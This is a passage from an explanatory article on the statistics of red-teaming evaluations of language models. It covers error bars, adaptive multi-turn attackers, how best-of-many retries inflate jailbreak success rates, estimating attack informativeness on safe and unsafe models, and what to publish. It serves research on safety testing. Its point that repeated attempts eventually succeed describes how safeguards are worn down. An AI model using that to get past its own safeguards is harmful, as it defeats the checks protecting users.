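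*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the standard formula for error bars is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that the usual correction for grouped data doesn't fix this. It gets better results from a Bayesian model that represents the groups directly.

Published reports often leave out the information needed for any of this. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the total number of bad responses. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts sometimes produce a bad response, but not how often a user would get one.

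An attacker that adapts to each reply creates the same difficulty. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would start over with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge from the first.

### Attacks that succeed on every model

A high success rate isn't necessarily strong evidence, however large the sample. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack succeeds on an unsafe model and q₀ the chance that it succeeds on a safe one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of

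(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability q₁ on an unsafe model and q₀ on a safe one. A successful attack multiplies the odds that the tested model is unsafe by q₁/q₀, and a failed attack multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). When q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a success raises the odds ninefold and a failure cuts them to one ninth. When both are 90%, each factor is 1 and the result provides no evidence about whether the model is unsafe. The attack success rate on the unsafe model is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone can't show how informative the attack is.

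An attack can succeed on a safe model because the goal is harmless, as with the question about dating apps, or because the judge raises false alarms. It can also succeed because it was tried many times. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time on an unsafe model and 1% of the time on an acceptable one. With one try, a success is five times as likely on the unsafe model. With 50 tries, the chance of at least one success is 92% on the unsafe model and 39% on the acceptable one, a ratio of only 2.3. With 1,000 tries, the attack almost always succeeds at least once on both, so a success is almost no evidence that the model is unsafe. Recording how many tries succeeded, instead of whether any did, avoids this problem. If no try succeeds, the evidence of safety is stronger the more tries there were.

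A tester can estimate q₁ by running the attack on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe. An upper limit on q₀ is still useful because it gives a minimum for how well the attack distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones.

### What to publish

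Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because other researchers' records weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading AI companies and found only one harm rate reported with both an exact count of failures and an exact number of trials. Kaur, Bin Safi, and Nguyen and colleagues each list what testers should report. The table combines their main points with a few that follow from the problems above.

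| What to publish | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| One row per answer, labelled by goal, attempt and settings | Calculate one-shot and best-of-K rates and see how they vary between goals |
| Each judge's score, with its version and full instructions | Apply a different threshold or voting rule |
| Human labels for a sample of each victim model's answers | Correct for the judge's errors |
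| The group of similar prompts to which each prompt belongs | Calculate error ranges that allow for clustering |
| The rule for ending a conversation or a series of tries | Tell a failed attempt from one that never took place |
| Results for unchanged requests with the same number of tries | Separate the effect of the attack from that of repetition |
| Results on models known to be unsafe and thought to be safe | Judge how much evidence a success or failure provides |

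Some of this requires only saving files, but repeated attempts require many more answers and judgements. A test with 100 goals, one answer per goal and three judges needs 100 answers and 300 judgements. With 50 answers per goal, it needs 5,000 answers and 15,000 judgements. Stopping at the first success saves money but gives the tester much less information about how often each goal succeeds. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 159 goals, 50 attempts per goal determined the fitted curve almost as precisely as 1,000, so a moderate number may be enough.

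Publication can also help attackers, and developers could train on the prompts until the test no longer measured anything. Owiredu-Ashley released ADVERSA's code, scores and judges' explanations but withheld the attack prompts. Bin Safi published the labels and an identifier for each answer but restricts access to the answers. Maple and colleagues withhold the exact attacks used in the MLCommons benchmark and reserve the evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

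Labels without the text of the prompts and answers are a reasonable minimum for public release. Readers can use them to recalculate rates, thresholds and error ranges if identifiers show which answers share a goal and which goals are similar. Checking whether a goal was harmful or a judge was right still requires reading the prompts and answers, so someone independent needs access to those too.
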